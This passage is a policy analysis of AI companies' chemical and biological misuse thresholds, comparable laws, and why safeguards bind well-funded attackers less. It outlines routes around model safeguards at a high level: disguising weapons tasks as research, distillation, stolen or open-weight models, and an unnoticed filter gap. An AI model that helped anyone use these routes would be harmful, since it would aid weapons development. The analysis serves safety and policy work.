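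The filters also reflect the assumption that attackers are novices. In its February report, Anthropic assumes that the main danger is an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it is less confident in its safeguards if brief exchanges are enough. Mowshowitz thinks they could be, because an attacker may be missing only one or two things. A well-staffed team is more likely to be in that position than a novice.

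Anthropic also offers outside testers rewards of up to $45,000 for finding weaknesses in the filters. In February 2026, all eight harmful questions in this programme were about biology. Its results are therefore good evidence about biological misuse but only indirect evidence about chemical misuse.

### OpenAI and Google

The table compares Anthropic's thresholds with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

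| Threshold | Weapon | Attacker | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Known chemical or biological | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Catastrophic", no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Novel chemical or biological | Well-resourced team | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Known chemical or biological | Novices with a basic relevant background | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
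| OpenAI, Critical | Highly dangerous novel threat, or a biological threat that AI can produce without human help | Experts, or no skilled person at all | Same as above |
| Google, CBRN uplift | CBRN | Attackers with low to medium resources | "Severe", no figure |

OpenAI's figures come from the definition of severe harm that applies to its whole framework. They are low enough to include a chemical attack like the one on Halabja, so the definition could cover many more chemical attacks than Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. However, OpenAI's example of a novel threat is biological. Google covers the most kinds of weapon and includes attackers with moderate resources, but it has no separate threshold for the best-funded attackers.

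None of the three has a threshold specifically for a well-resourced group that wants a known chemical weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both pair known weapons with novices and novel weapons with more capable people, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo fits neither pairing.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. The researchers found that companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to search systematically for risks they had not yet identified.

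Thresholds that each cover a single pathway make that last problem worse. If a company tests only whether AI can replace a specialist, it is unlikely to notice that AI has made a weapon cheaper to build or reduced the number of people an attack requires. A company that assesses each pathway separately can also miss a high total risk. SaferAI's scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite. The rewrite added regular risk reports, but the new threshold still describes one main pathway.

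### What laws count as a catastrophe

Laws on advanced AI use much lower figures than the companies do, and they don't usually specify who the attacker is.

| Law or code | Weapons | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | CBRN | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | CBRN | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
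| EU code of practice (2025) | CBRN, including accidents | No figure |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act follows California's definition. Both states' laws also cover some harms from AI systems that act on their own.

COVID-19 killed about 300,000 times as many people as California's figure of 50. The average chemical attack by Assad's government killed or injured 58 people, so it would be large enough for California's definition if nearly all the injuries were serious. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would probably be large enough too. A chemical attack can therefore be large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's definition but far too small for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold.

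California's definition also requires the model to give expert-level assistance in making or releasing the weapon. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. This exclusion may matter more for chemistry than for virology if, as the Amazon trial suggests, good chemical information is easier to find online. The law also excludes lawful activities of the US federal government.

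The EU code has the broadest definition. For all four kinds of weapon, it covers AI that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people and AI that significantly increases the impact they can achieve. But "significantly" is vague, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether the code covers a model that might help kill 50 people.

These laws mostly require companies to assess risks, publish their approach and report serious incidents. They don't require a particular filter or set a standard for how well it must recognise questions about nerve agents. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents, so its own thresholds don't cover everything it has to consider.

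### Why safeguards bind capable attackers less

Company safeguards only work on people who use the company's product. A funded group can instead wait for an open-weight model to catch up, so safeguards on the best models only delay it by up to a year. Most novices would give up before a year had passed, but the delay matters much less to a state programme, which can wait and do other work in the meantime.

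Some governments can train their own models, and others may be able to steal one. Anthropic said in February that its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. Foreign developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which may copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

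Anthropic also lets some users work without its filters. In February these included up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company and anyone using its service for US officials with security clearances. Both exceptions are reasonable because scientists need to study diseases and governments need to defend against weapons. But product safeguards don't control what a government does with a model it is trusted to use, and California's exemption leaves the same gap in the law.

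Anthropic warns that sophisticated users can also disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. A stricter filter would stop more disguised requests, but it would also block many people working on medicines. Anthropic doubts that it could make the risk from novel weapons very low this way without doing society more harm than good.

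Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who help train its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered problems were more likely than it had thought, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Attackers with money and patience are the most likely to find and exploit such a gap.

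Safeguards can still be useful against organisations. The scientists described in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure presumably could have used open-weight models but preferred Claude, so losing access to it probably hindered them somewhat.

### Sharing intelligence and usage data

Product safeguards can't stop every capable attacker, but pooling classified intelligence and usage data, as Hersman and Nelson propose, could help detect some of the attackers they miss. In the case disclosed in September, for example, Anthropic could see what the scientists asked but not whether their institutes were building weapons. An intelligence agency might know about the institutes without knowing about the requests.

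An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose that 1 in 100 research projects flagged by a company supports a weapons programme. A government checks its files on the institute behind one of them and finds evidence that is twenty times as likely to turn up for a weapons laboratory as for a civilian one. The chance that the project supports weapons rises from 1% to about 17%. That is high enough to justify a closer look, but about five in six such projects would still be innocent, so banning everyone on a shared list would hurt many ordinary scientists.

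The proposal works best for people using a company's product. It can't reveal what someone does with an open-weight or stolen model, and some attackers would switch to one if they learned that companies were sharing their requests. It also depends on good records. During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, the company didn't log the contractor conversations that should have raised an alarm, so it would have had no alerts to share.

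If officials and company staff judge cases in secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are catching weapons scientists or harassing foreign researchers. Security clearances are also national, so an arrangement between the US government and American companies might leave out allied governments and the OPCW, which wants to develop its own list of warning signs. An independent reviewer with access to the secret evidence could publish general findings, such as how many cases the partners examined and how many proved to be mistakes. Andrew Weber, the former US defence official, reviewed Anthropic's September report before its release, according to Volz, but a review of one company's report is much less than regular oversight.

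It would probably be safest to start by sharing warning signs rather than users' conversations. Governments could tell companies which patterns to look for without naming their sources, and companies could report only the cases that staff had reviewed. Anthropic has promised something similar. If a model crosses its novel-weapons threshold, the company will identify the most worrying pathways, recommend ways to detect them early, and share these with policymakers. But that promise might never take effect for a funded group working on a known chemical weapon, so a sharing agreement would need to cover such groups explicitly.
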